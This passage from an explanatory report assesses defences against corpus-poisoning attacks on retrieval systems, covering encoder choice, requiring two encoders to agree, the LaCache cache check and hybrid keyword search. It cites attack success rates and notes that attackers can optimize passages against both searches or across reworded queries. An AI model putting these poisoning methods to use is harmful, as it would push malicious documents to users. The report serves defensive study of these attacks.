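The operator has to recompute the whole index for each switch to a new embedding model, and retrieval quality may rise or fall. The benefit of switching lasts only until the attacker identifies the new model and optimizes passages on it. Published tests don't show how often an operator would need to switch.

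Defenders who choose an encoder that resists direct attack don't have to rely on keeping it secret. GTE is one candidate because HotFlip failed completely on it, though a stronger attack might succeed. GTE also coped well with misspelled queries. In 2026 tests by Li and colleagues on MS MARCO, misspellings lowered retrieval quality by only 6 to 12 per cent for GTE, Qwen3-Embedding and Linq, compared with about 42 per cent for Contriever.

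Attackers can also directly target a different type of retriever. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ColBERT, which compares texts token by token. Fifty passages of 50 tokens reached the top 20 for 11.5 per cent of NQ queries, and lengthening them to 250 tokens raised the rate to 20.1 per cent.

### Requiring two encoders to agree

A system could run two unrelated encoders and return only passages that both encoders rank highly. An adversarial passage could then succeed no more often than it does on the encoder that is harder to attack. If it reached the top ten for 90 per cent of queries on encoder A and 5 per cent on encoder B, the combined system would return it for at most 5 per cent.

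No published test of this rule on document retrieval seems to exist. The closest is a test of LaCache, a semantic cache by Liang and colleagues. Before reusing a stored answer, LaCache generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the start of the stored one. Liang and colleagues varied how many embedding models had to score the two openings as similar, from one to four. The four were BGE-large, MiniLM, MPNet and Qwen3-Embedding.

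One model stopped about 99 per cent of two types of attack. For two harder types, requiring four models instead of one cut the success rate by a factor of two to four. The share of legitimate paraphrased questions that received a stored answer also fell, from 91 to 86 per cent.

The gain was much smaller than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. If four independent checks each wrongly accepted 10 per cent of attacks, together they would accept 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent, a thousandfold reduction. Liang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlation between embedding models and suggest using more diverse ones. The experiment also differs from corpus poisoning because the embedding models compared the language model's answers, and the attacker could optimize the stored prompt but had little control over those answers.

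A strict agreement rule could have greater drawbacks in document search. Encoders return different passages for some ordinary queries, which allowed Garra and colleagues to identify encoders from their top three passages. The rule would discard legitimate passages for those queries. The system would also have to store two indexes and encode each query twice.

### Combining an encoder with keyword search

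Keyword search differs from an encoder more than a second encoder does, and many systems already combine the two in what engineers call hybrid search. *Semantic Chameleon* tested this as a defence. It rescales the scores from vector search (v) and from BM25 (b) to lie between 0 and 1 for each query, then mixes them:

score = α × v + (1 − α) × b

Suppose an adversarial passage has the highest possible vector score, 1.0, but a keyword score of 0 because it contains no query words. A legitimate passage has a vector score of 0.8 and a keyword score of 0.6. With α = 0.5, the adversarial passage gets 0.50 and the legitimate one 0.70. The adversarial passage ranks higher only if α is above 0.75, that is, if the system relies mostly on the encoder.

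The main experiment inserted pairs of attack documents into 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site on computer security. An attack succeeded if both of its documents reached the top five results. With vector search alone, 19 of 50 attacks succeeded (38 per cent). With keyword search added, none succeeded at any of the three weights tested (α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), though with only 50 attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

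The abstract's claim that hybrid search can "eliminate this attack class" is too strong. When the attacker optimized for both kinds of search at once, 20 to 44 per cent of attacks succeeded, though this test used a smaller sample of 2,000 documents, where there is less competition. In another test, on 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both attack documents reached the top five in all 25 trials, with or without keyword search. Users would have received the malicious documents, but the study counts these trials as failures because the documents also appeared for 92 to 100 per cent of harmless queries, and it requires a successful attack to stay hidden.

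The study did not measure how hybrid search affects retrieval quality on ordinary queries. It cites earlier work in which hybrid search improves quality, so this defence may reduce quality less than requiring two encoders to agree. The effect will depend on the weight, because a low α relies more on keyword search, which works poorly when a question and its answer use different words.

Both kinds of combination work best against texts that exploit the peculiarities of one encoder. A passage that copies the question can score well on two encoders and on BM25, so neither defence can be expected to stop it. Chang and colleagues found that rewording the user's question before searching lowered the success of their optimized prefixes by less than 10 percentage points on most datasets. Optimizing each prefix for several wordings at once restored the attack's full success rate.
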